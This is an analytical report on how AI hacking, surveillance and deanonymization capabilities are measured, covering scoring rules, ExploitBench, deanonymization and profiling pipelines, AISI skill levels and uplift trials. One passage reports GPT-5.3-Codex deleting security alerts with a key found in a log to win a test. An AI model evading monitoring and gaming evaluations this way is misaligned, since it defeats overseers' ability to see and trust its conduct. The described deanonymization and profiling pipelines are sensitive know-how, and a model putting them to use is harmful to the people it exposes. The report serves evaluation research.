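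The benchmark is weaker evidence about politics than its design suggests. The tags are hobbies and topics that people chose to display, and Wang and colleagues designed the test with services such as recommendation systems in mind. Their licence forbids using the data to track individuals. They also kept only users who posted regularly on varied subjects, whereas a surveillance office would have to deal with the many people who hardly post. Newer models may do better than these 14, but their scores would still cover only the interests of active users.

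### Stages without a test

Studies have only partly tested the collection step. In most of the inference studies, the researchers had already gathered the posts. Casoria and Romano tested extraction from participants' real social media pages, and their system scored 97.3% on a measure that accounts for both missed and false details. But according to *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a group of studies that automated collection tested it only in constrained, English-language settings on the ordinary web. None tried encrypted platforms or material falsified to mislead the collector.

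None of the studies here tests whether a model can select people from a population, which is what the strike office needs. In StreamProfileBench, a model chooses tags for one person. A model could describe each worker fairly well and still rank them badly, for example by putting everyone who complains about pay above the few who arrange meetings.

Tests of the acting stage exist only where acting means deceiving someone. Casoria and Romano's system predicted, significantly better than chance, how participants would rank personalised approaches of the kind an attacker might use. When acting means dismissing or arresting someone, the model may contribute little, and testing it would be irrelevant.

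Surveillance evaluations also have no counterpart to the cyber range. Such a test would have one model take an operation from raw data to a finished list, so errors in linking would affect the inferences, as they would in a real office. Researchers could build it from an invented town whose residents have accounts and records on several services, but it would need far more than SopriBench's 50 users.

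Testing whether a model will help with surveillance can't fill these gaps. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT, covering tasks such as planning camera networks and locating individuals. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33. The results show what it would help with in spring 2026, but not how well surveillance systems built with that guidance would work.

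### Whether the historical record is good enough

A sceptic could accept the five stages but doubt that anyone can derive skills from them as OpenAI did. Investigators often reconstruct what hackers did after a break-in, and Google DeepMind could draw on a large collection of these reconstructions. But a surveillance agency has no reason to let outsiders reconstruct its work, and the people it watches may never find out they were watched.

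The record is thin but contains usable cases, several of which Hussain gathers from earlier research. SKYNET, a programme of the US National Security Agency, analysed the communication records of 55 million people in Afghanistan and Pakistan to estimate how likely each was to have links to terrorism. China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly connects identity cards with physical characteristics and checks continuously for behaviour that the authorities regard as a sign of unrest. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug a social media monitoring tool intended to identify human rights protests and pass the findings to Chinese authorities.

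These descriptions are enough for a first list of skills: joining records about one person, scoring people by a criterion that the user sets, and recognising relevant events among many posts. They don't show how many analysts each stage needed or how often the system was wrong, so an evaluator couldn't find the bottlenecks from them alone. Google DeepMind also went beyond the record for its cost figures, giving experts a description of each attack and asking them for estimates. Former intelligence analysts and private investigators could give similar estimates for surveillance, though these would be open to the same doubts.

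A more serious problem is that only some cases become public. People know about these programmes because of leaks, investigative reporting, or a company that caught its own users. All three programmes are state operations, so they offer little guidance on what an employer or a stalker needs, and a tier for employers would need its own cases. The hacking record has a similar bias, because it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed, but it covers criminals as well as governments.

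For a state agency, though, the known cases already suggest a task, which is picking a small number of people out of a very large population. SKYNET and the Chinese platform both had to do this, so an evaluator who followed OpenAI's method would need a benchmark for it.

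## Scoring attacks: captured flags, repeated attempts and error rates

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a few lines of code can check whether the model succeeded by comparing its submission with the correct flag. Flags are usually long, arbitrary strings, so a model is very unlikely to guess one. The program rejects wrong submissions without penalty and lets the model continue, so a model can be wrong fifty times and still get full marks.

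The program doesn't check how the model got the flag, though. In one of OpenAI's cyber range scenarios, GPT-5.3-Codex had to reach a flag without setting off too many alarms. It set off too many, then used a key it found in a set-up log to delete the alerts and took the flag. OpenAI treated this as an oversight in the test and fixed it. Some testers add a second check. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 known software flaws, the model must retrieve a freshly generated flag, and an AI judge then checks whether it used the intended flaw, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

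### Counting repeated attempts

A model can fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt, so testers run each task several times and need a rule for combining the results. The usual notation is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. OpenAI used three different rules for GPT-5.3-Codex. It has since retired two of the tests, the CTF set and CVE-Bench, because models were scoring close to the maximum on them.

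| Test | Attempts per task | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF tasks | 16 | Any success in 12 tries (pass@12) |
| CVE-Bench | 3 | Average success in one try (pass@1) |
| Cyber range | 16 | At least one success in the 16 |

The rule matters a great deal. If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

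1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of success per try has about a 72% chance of passing at least once in 12 tries (1 − 0.9¹²) and about an 81% chance in 16. The same model would score 10% under pass@1.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks a necessary insight will fail for the same reason each time. Models with similar pass@12 scores can therefore differ greatly. Suppose one model has a 10% chance on every task in a set of 100, while another always solves 72 of them and never solves the rest. Both score about 72% on pass@12, but they score 10% and 72% on pass@1.

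Real results show the same effect on a smaller scale. The security firm Irregular tested two OpenAI models on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, more than twice Sol's 27%, although it solved only one and a half times as many scenarios.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is a good way to measure the most a model can do. A developer that wants to rule out a capability tier should score this way, because one working attack in 16 tries shows that the model can produce it. Some attackers also need only one success. A criminal with a copy of the target software can test exploits on it all week and use only the one that works. If each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time, a working exploit costs $500 on average.

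The average success rate on a single try is useful for questions about reliability, such as how much it would cost to attack many targets. A model that succeeds on nine tries in ten needs about 1,100 attempts to break into 1,000 similar systems, while one that succeeds on one try in ten needs about 10,000.

### Partial credit in ExploitBench

These rules all treat an attempt as a success or a failure, so they don't show how close a failed attempt came. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) scores the intermediate steps toward an exploit. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has up to 300 turns to build an exploit.

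ExploitBench has 16 capability flags, which are yes-or-no marks for things the model has demonstrated, not hidden strings. They fall into five levels, from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest). For each level, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of three models earned at least one flag. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was unreleased when Lee and Brumley published their results in May 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were public.

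| Level | Flags | What the model's code must do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Run the faulty part of the program | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | 3 | Make the vulnerable version misbehave when the fixed one does not | 37 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | Locate, forge, read or change data inside V8's protected memory area | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | Find, read or change memory outside that area | 21 | 2 | 0 |
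| 1 | 2 | Take control of what the program does next, or run the attacker's own code | 18 | 1 | 0 |

A test that counted only full success, meaning running the attacker's own code, would have scored both GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 at zero. The ladder shows that GPT-5.5 could often turn a crash into partial control, while Haiku 4.5 rarely caused a crash.

The grader checks most of the higher flags with a small challenge that has a random answer. To test whether the model's code can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number there that the code must return. The code must succeed in three rounds, each with a new number, so a model can't pass by copying an earlier answer. The model may call the grader any number of times, and it keeps every flag it earns.

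Lee and Brumley's main score combines the flags from three separate attempts, so it measures the upper end of what a model can do, and they report reliability separately. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview ran its own code at least once, it typically did so in two attempts out of three. OpenAI gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts achieves code execution. By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes benchmark results, charts the average share of flags a model earns per attempt.

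A model might earn eight of a flaw's 16 flags on one attempt and only two of those same eight on each of four other attempts. Counting every flag earned on at least one attempt gives a score of 8 ÷ 16, or 50%. Averaging the five attempts gives 3.2 ÷ 16, or 20%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% under OpenAI's rule in September 2026. OpenAI thinks Astra's knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different flaw in V8 and used that to run its own code.

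### Precision and recall

Deanonymization has no equivalent of a captured flag, because a wrong name looks just like a right one. Repeated attempts don't solve the problem. Twelve attempts might produce four different names, and pass@12 would count this as a success if one was right, even though the user wouldn't know which.

Researchers report both precision, the share of claimed matches that are correct, and recall, the share of true matches that the attacker finds. Suppose 1,000 anonymous accounts belong to people in a database. If an attacker names the owners of 200 accounts and is right about 180, precision is 90% and recall is 18%. The attacker can usually raise precision by naming people only when very confident, but this lowers recall, a tradeoff that a single accuracy figure would not show.

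Research on membership inference, the attempt to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, ran into this problem earlier. The privacy leak is of a different kind, but the lesson about scoring still applies. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) criticised the common practice of reporting average accuracy over equal numbers of members and non-members. They compared two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some people with certainty, while the second is practically useless.

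Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in a real attack, which assumed that a model makes smaller errors on records it trained on. The attack was 60% accurate overall, but it was right only 48% of the time among the 1% of records it rated most likely to be members. The researchers recommended reporting the true-positive rate, or recall, at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members.

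They preferred this to precision because precision depends on how common members are, which an attacker often doesn't know. The drawback is that a tiny false-positive rate can still produce many false claims when members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, therefore recalculate precision for a population in which only a tenth of the records are members:

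precision = (m × TPR) ÷ (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

An attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% has 99% precision when half the records are members of the training data, but about 92% when a tenth are. That is below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require before they call an attack reliable. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) retested the attack developed by Carlini's team. On models trained to avoid memorising their data, the attack's precision fell well below the near-perfect level of earlier tests. The records it flagged most confidently also varied from one run to the next.

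### The large-scale deanonymization study

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both the 2021 paper and the later deanonymization study by Lermen and colleagues, which also focuses on results with few false claims.

Lermen and colleagues first needed cases with known answers. They explain that nobody can confirm that a model has found the right person behind a truly anonymous account, and that trying to find out could harm that person. They built their test cases in two ways. In the first, they took people who had publicly linked their own accounts, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and tested whether a model could restore the connection. In the second, they split one person's posts into two profiles and tested whether a model could match them.

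They built three datasets for the main experiments:

| Dataset | What the attacker matches | People to match | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | A professional profile with an account on a technology forum | 987 | About 89,000 |
| Reddit film communities | Posts in the largest film forum with the same user's posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 |
| Reddit over time | A user's older posts with their newer ones, at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 |

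The attack has four steps:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads a person's posts and summarises the details that might identify them, such as jobs, places and interests.
2. **Search.** Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then finds the closest candidates, which in the LinkedIn test meant the nearest 100.
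3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks one or none. In the LinkedIn test, a stronger model then checked the chosen pair.
4. **Calibrate.** The attacker ranks the proposed matches by confidence and keeps only those above a cut-off. In the LinkedIn test, the confidence score came from the checking model. In the test of Reddit over time, a model compared proposed matches two at a time, as in a chess tournament, and ranked them by the results.

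The baseline was an older method without language models. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to link anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on IMDb. Their method gave more weight to rarely rated films. Lermen and colleagues adapted the method to each dataset. For LinkedIn, they described each person by 332 possible attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages, and gave rare ones more weight.

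The table gives the LinkedIn results as recall at two levels of precision. "Effort" is how much reasoning the checking model did before it answered.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and Search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With Reason, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With Reason, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Adding the reasoning step roughly doubled recall at 90% precision and raised it from 4.4% to 45.1% at 99%. The gain is larger at 99% because Search produces good shortlists, but its similarity scores are a poor guide to certainty. Two engineers with similar careers may have nearly identical embeddings, so a high score isn't strong evidence that they are the same person. A model that reads both profiles can notice that they studied in different countries.

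Recall of 45.1% at 99% precision means 445 correct matches among 987 people and only four or five wrong ones, so a few more or fewer errors would change the result substantially. In a separate analysis of how the size of the candidate pool affects the attack, the researchers found recall of only 33.0% at 99% precision with the same pool of about 89,000 candidates. Recall at 90% precision differed less between the two analyses, at 54.2% and 55.2%.

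Increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 candidates lowered recall at 90% precision only from 68.3% to 55.2%. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to a recall of about 45% with a million candidates, though nobody has tested the attack at that scale.

Film posts alone were much harder to match. Recall on the Reddit film dataset was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, compared with zero at 99% for the older method. Almost half of these users had only one film in common between their two sets of posts. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for those users and 48.1% for users with ten or more films in common. In the test of Reddit over time, the full attack found about a third of the users at 99% precision.

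The researchers also gave an AI agent a web search tool and 338 anonymised Hacker News profiles, but no fixed list of candidates. It correctly identified the people behind 226 profiles and gave the wrong name for 25, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

People who link their accounts in public may care less about anonymity than others, and the anonymised profiles kept details such as universities and home cities. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may therefore be too high for people who are trying to hide. They argue that the rate of false claims should carry over to real attacks, because a careful attacker has no reason to make more wrong guesses about an ordinary profile. Their argument is plausible for accounts that reveal little, since the attacker can decline to name anyone. It is less certain for people who plant misleading details,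 a case that none of the three datasets was designed to test.

### Comparisons with other tests

The older method's near-zero scores reflect the data as much as the method, which Narayanan and Shmatikov designed for structured records such as film ratings. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) returned to the Netflix data. In the hardest setting, a classical matching method found 56.0% of identities and AI agents found 79.2%, a far smaller gap than in free text.

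In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) avoided the problem of missing answers by writing 822 synthetic interviews based on public facts about real people, so they knew whom each interview described. The best five of their 15 model set-ups each named about 47–48% of the people correctly. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, keeping only the claims that the model itself labelled "High" or "Very High" confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could apply the same filter without knowing any of the answers.

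However, a confidence label doesn't mean the same thing for every model. Claims that Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled "High" were right 44% of the time, while those it labelled "Very High" were right 97%. When Wen and Li removed web search from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, precision on its "Very High" claims fell from 99% to 55%. A tester would therefore have to measure precision again after changing the model or its tools.

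Wen and Li also told models to protect privacy. Some set-ups then named nobody, although their searches had found the right person in up to 62% of the interviews. A tester who scored only the final answers would conclude that these models couldn't identify people. OpenAI addresses a similar problem in its biology tests by also reporting a score that counts refusals as successes, so that refusals don't make a model look less capable. That adjustment would not work for precision, because a model that withholds a name has made no claim to check.

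Memory, by contrast, raises scores. In Wen and Li's tests, three of the models named 15% to 28% of the people without any web search.

### A hundred thousand accounts

Even a high-precision attack can wrongly identify many people when run at scale. Suppose someone runs the LinkedIn attack on 100,000 accounts, each with a true match among the candidates, at 45.1% recall and 99% precision. The attacker finds 45,100 correct matches. Those are 99% of all the matches claimed, so the total is about 45,556, of which about 456 are wrong.

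Now suppose that only a tenth of the accounts have a match, and the other 90,000 belong to people who aren't in the candidate database. If the attacker still makes a false claim about 0.456% of all accounts, there are still 456 wrong names but far fewer right ones.

| Accounts with a true match | Right | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (all) | 45,100 | 456 | 99% |
| 10,000 (a tenth) | 4,510 | 456 | 91% |
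| 1,000 (a hundredth) | 451 | 456 | 50% |

The LinkedIn test can't show whether the false-claim rate would hold, because every person in it had a match. Lermen and colleagues say that this is the best case for an attacker, and they studied accounts without a match separately, using the dataset of Reddit posts over time. They added 5,000 users who had no matching profile among the candidates and measured two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of accounts with a match for which the attacker picks the wrong person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of accounts without a match for which the attacker names anyone at all. If a share π of the accounts have a match, then

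precision = (π × TPR) ÷ (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

The calculation for the 10,000 matched accounts assumed that the FMR and FPIR were both 0.456%. The FPIR could well be higher, because the closest lookalike comes first when the right person is missing from the candidates, whereas the right person, if present, usually ranks above any lookalikes. If the FPIR were 1% and the FMR stayed at 0.456%, the attacker would make about 946 false claims instead of 456, and precision would be about 83%.

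An attacker who expects few matches can accept only those it is most confident in. Lermen and colleagues calculated how well this would work for their attack using Search and Reason without the tournament. Recall at 90% precision never fell below about 9%, even when only one account in 10,000 had a match. They conclude that an attacker could still find some of the few people who are identifiable.

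The evidence for that last case is thin. Among 100,000 accounts, only ten would have a match, and the attacker would find about one of them. To keep precision at 90%, the attacker could make false claims about at most about one in a million unmatched accounts. The researchers had only 5,000 unmatched accounts, and a single false claim among them would have cut precision to about 4%, so the result implies they saw none at that cut-off. But zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6 in 10,000, and at that rate precision would be under 2%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million unmatched accounts without a single false claim.

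## Comparing models with people: skill levels, expert hours and uplift

Several tier definitions refer to people's skill levels. Amazon's describes a moderately skilled attacker, and OpenAI's High tier for biology describes a novice with some relevant training. A success rate alone can't show whether a model fits such a definition, because solving 60% of a set of tasks might match the ability of beginners or experts, depending on the tasks. For hacking, testers link scores to human ability by grading tasks according to the experience they require, estimating how long an expert would need, or observing people attempt attacks with and without a model.

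### Skill levels

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models since 2023, sorts its hacking exercises into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need to solve them. The table shows the levels as of July 2026, taken from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which used 70 of the institute's 96 exercises.

| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks |
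|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, models succeeded on fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. By late 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The news site The Decoder put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 85% on apprentice tasks in April 2026, and about 95% on technical non-expert tasks. No model had solved an expert task before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. By December, GPT-6 Astra was breaking into AISI's hardest cyber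 range in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

The percentages make the skill levels look more exact than they are. The *Trends Report* equates apprentice level with under a year of experience, while the July table gives one to three years, so a developer who wrote "apprentice-level" into a tier would have to specify which it meant. The July set has only eight expert tasks, so each task changes the expert score by 12.5 points. Scores also depend on the tools around the model. AISI once raised a model's score by nearly 10 points in two weeks by improving its instructions and the software it used to run commands.

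A model's success at a higher level also doesn't guarantee success at the lower ones. A security expert with ten years' experience could presumably solve almost any apprentice task, but Mythos Preview failed about 15% of the time on apprentice tasks while succeeding on most expert ones. This is partly because AISI allowed far more computation on the harder tasks. It capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for the lower two levels and 50 million for the upper two.

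Assessors can also mistake the level of a task for the kind of person the model would help. AISI gives tasks directly to the model, so success on apprentice-level tasks doesn't show that the model would help an apprentice. A real apprentice could probably have solved the task anyway, so the model might only save them some time. A beginner has more to gain, but must describe the problem, notice bad advice and know how to use good advice. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of an in-person CTF competition, found that skilled participants gave the AI more technical detail and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks.

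### Time horizons

Human working time offers a finer scale than four levels. AISI assigns each task the time a human expert would need to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a chosen success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that the institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. Those estimates could be too high or too low.

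Testers run the model on every task and work out how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. One common way to describe the fall is a logistic curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert takes on a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. On a task that takes an expert 15 minutes, the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25), or 80%. Its 50% horizon is an hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Published horizons can differ widely just because they use different success rates.

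AISI prefers the 80% version. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled AISI's own and the model used no more than 2.5 million tokens on each. The model might take more or less time than the expert.

The horizon has grown quickly, and the estimates of how quickly have changed with it.

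| Source of the estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Early 2023 to 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| AISI's analysis of METR's results | Software engineering | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

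If the horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold. Some of the change in AISI's figure is probably due to the newer estimate starting later, when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Lyptus, a safety research firm that tested its tasks with ten security professionals, found a similar acceleration between its longer and shorter periods, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When AISI left out any single model, its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

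Then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either AISI trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because its tasks were no longer hard enough. Only six took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. A horizon is the task length at which success drops to 80%, so a test can't locate it if success never drops that far.

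AISI could calculate a horizon for these models only by capping their tokens, because their success rates were too high without the cap. But the cap also leads to underestimates of what the models can do. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models make productive use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than standard tests allow. AISI later found that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models seem to be improving, so a doubling time holds only for the token budget used to measure it.

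Even a perfect time horizon would not show whether a person gains from the model. AISI notes that models fail at some tasks people finish quickly but easily do others that people find hard. An attacker might get plenty of help with the ten-hour part of an operation and still be stuck on a ten-minute step that the model can't do.

### Trials with and without a model

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model improves people's performance. Meta ran an early one in 2024 for CyberSecEval 3, its set of cyber tests. Sixty-two employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with the internet and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. Meta found no significant improvement with the model. However, everyone worked without the model first, so Meta could not separate the model's help from the practice people got on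 the first challenge.

Random assignment solves this problem. AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Only half could use leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. They had eight hours to work on three complete attack chains, in which each step led to the next.

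Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to most of the results. Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, novices with a model were 18 percentage points more likely to finish than novices without one, and technical participants were 5 points more likely. Novices gained most on the first questions, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. The model seemed to give beginners some basic skills and a reason to keep going, without making them much better at what followed.

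Those results leave room for a large effect. Suppose the trial had about 40 novices in each group, and 20% of those without a model finished the easiest chain. An observed gain of 18 points would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +38 points, so the trial could not rule out either no effect or a near tripling of the number of successful novices. A developer that wants to rule out novice uplift needs the upper end of the interval to be low, which takes many more participants than detecting a large effect.

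Aguirre and colleagues also compared speeds. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with a model were 2.2 times faster than novices without one, and technical participants with a model were 1.4 times faster than those without, though again the differences were not significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If the model helped some weaker participants finish, but slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed and make the model look less useful.

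Refusals lowered the measured uplift too. Models refused at least one request from half of the people with AI access, and 40% of those people had to ask at least three more times. The trial therefore measured the help that models gave with their safeguards on, which may be less than they can give.

The trial's largest limitation was its date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues returned to the same challenges with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands on the user's computer. With the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process froze. Most of the trial's participants could not carry out the advice they got from chatbots, a step that an agent does for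 the user.

No novices took part in this follow-up, so it was not another uplift trial. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would still struggle to install the tool. In at least one run, a model had a head start because it used progress that a different model had left on a target system. But the gap between the two results is too large for these details to explain. The trial gave a fair picture of what chatbots did for novices in 2025, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to judge what agents could do for novices by April 2026.

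The training company Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest it ran in November 2025, the largest controlled comparison of AI agents and people on such tasks. In the contest, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents attempted 36 challenges. Of the AI teams, 73% solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams, and the gap was narrower among stronger teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. However, the teams chose which group to join. People able to connect an agent to a contest platform were probably more skilled or more motivated to begin with, so some of the 27-point gap may not be due to the AI.

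Smaller studies can suggest how novices learn, but they can't show how many would succeed. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), for instance, follows one beginner working with an AI hacking agent.

### Profiling for Pennies

Privacy research has produced a comparison with people too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, tested how much a stranger could learn about someone from public sources, starting with only a full name and a main employer or university. They built an agent called IcebergExplorer, which works in a loop:

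1. A model writes search queries from what it already knows about the person.
2. It scores each search result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and opens only the promising pages.
3. It checks that each page concerns the right person, and reads any images for text and clues about places.
4. It adds new facts to the profile, updates old ones and deletes those that the new evidence contradicts.
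5. It looks for conclusions that follow from several facts together, notes what is missing, and starts again.

The researchers divide personal information into three levels by how much work it takes to uncover. Directly identifiable information, such as an email address, turns up in an ordinary search. Contextually inferred information requires a reader to draw a conclusion from one source, as when a complaint about a hook turn places the writer in Melbourne. Aggregated mosaic information has to be pieced together from several sources. In one example, a student posts a conference acceptance email with the name blacked out, and another post mentions food near campus. The platform shows the student's city, which has only one university. The conference's public list of accepted papers then supplies the name.

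Participants in a survey of 60 people rated the deeper levels as more invasive. They disagreed about looking into someone's public information, with answers ranging from no invasion to a severe one.

For the main test, Chen and colleagues randomly picked 30 first authors of papers at a recent computer science conference, with their consent. People then checked every fact the systems reported. The table compares IcebergExplorer, run on three models, with a simpler method and human researchers. All figures are averages per person profiled.

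| Who built the profile | Facts reported | Share correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Human researchers | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found roughly 89 correct facts and 7 wrong ones in a little more time than the humans took to find 15 correct ones. Each profile cost less than $3. The paper's summary gives over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for under $3, which combines results from different set-ups. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes, while GPT-4o took five minutes but refused 30% of the time. GPT-4o used fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the claim could still be true of GPT-4o.

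The paper's "human experts" were three computer science PhD students, so the human comparison is weaker than that phrase suggests. They knew where researchers leave traces online, but professional investigators might have found more. Counting facts also favours the agent, because many of its facts concerned accomplishments and online accounts, and a person asked to profile somebody has little reason to write down all of them. "Share correct" measures precision, but recall is unknown because no one knows what either side missed. The comparison does show that an ordinary graduate student can do this task without error, and that an agent can do much more of it at a similar speed with a few mistakes.

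In a second test, 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations checked the facts IcebergExplorer reported about them. This is better evidence than the judgement of outside researchers, which many inference studies rely on. IcebergExplorer with GPT-4.1 took about six minutes per person and found 68 valid facts on average, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of what it reported. It correctly inferred one volunteer's weekly commute, family home location and approximate wealth by combining restaurant posts and location tags from two cities. No single post contained any of these three facts.

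Chen and colleagues also tested whether the profiles were useful by having models write job suggestions, product suggestions and post titles aimed at each volunteer. The volunteers compared these without knowing which profile each was based on, and preferred those based on IcebergExplorer's profiles 70% to 97% of the time, depending on the task and the rival method. This shows that the extra facts helped with persuasion, but not that anyone acted on what they read.

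Chen and colleagues treat their results as a likely upper bound because academics publish far more about themselves than most people do. The agent also started with a name, so the study measured profiling, and the agent would not help someone identify who is behind an anonymous account.

Human times for deanonymization are harder to find. Lermen and colleagues estimated, without timing it, that the work their attack does would take a dedicated investigator hours. The closest measurements are for related tasks. Chen and colleagues' students took 18 minutes to profile a named person, and the researchers in *Beyond Memorization* took 13 minutes to label an already collected Reddit profile. Neither task includes the search through thousands of candidates that makes deanonymization slow.

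### Expert hours and whole populations

Profiling is a minor skill by the standards of the cyber tests. An 18-minute task is barely longer than the 16-minute tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed with 80% reliability, and far shorter than the 12-hour hacking task that Mythos Preview solves every time. Profiling would probably count as technical non-expert on AISI's scale of skill levels. A threshold set in expert hours would place it far below the level of concern.

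But expert hours measure only how hard one case is, and an office that profiles a whole population is limited by the number of cases. At the students' speed, a million profiles would take about 304,000 hours.

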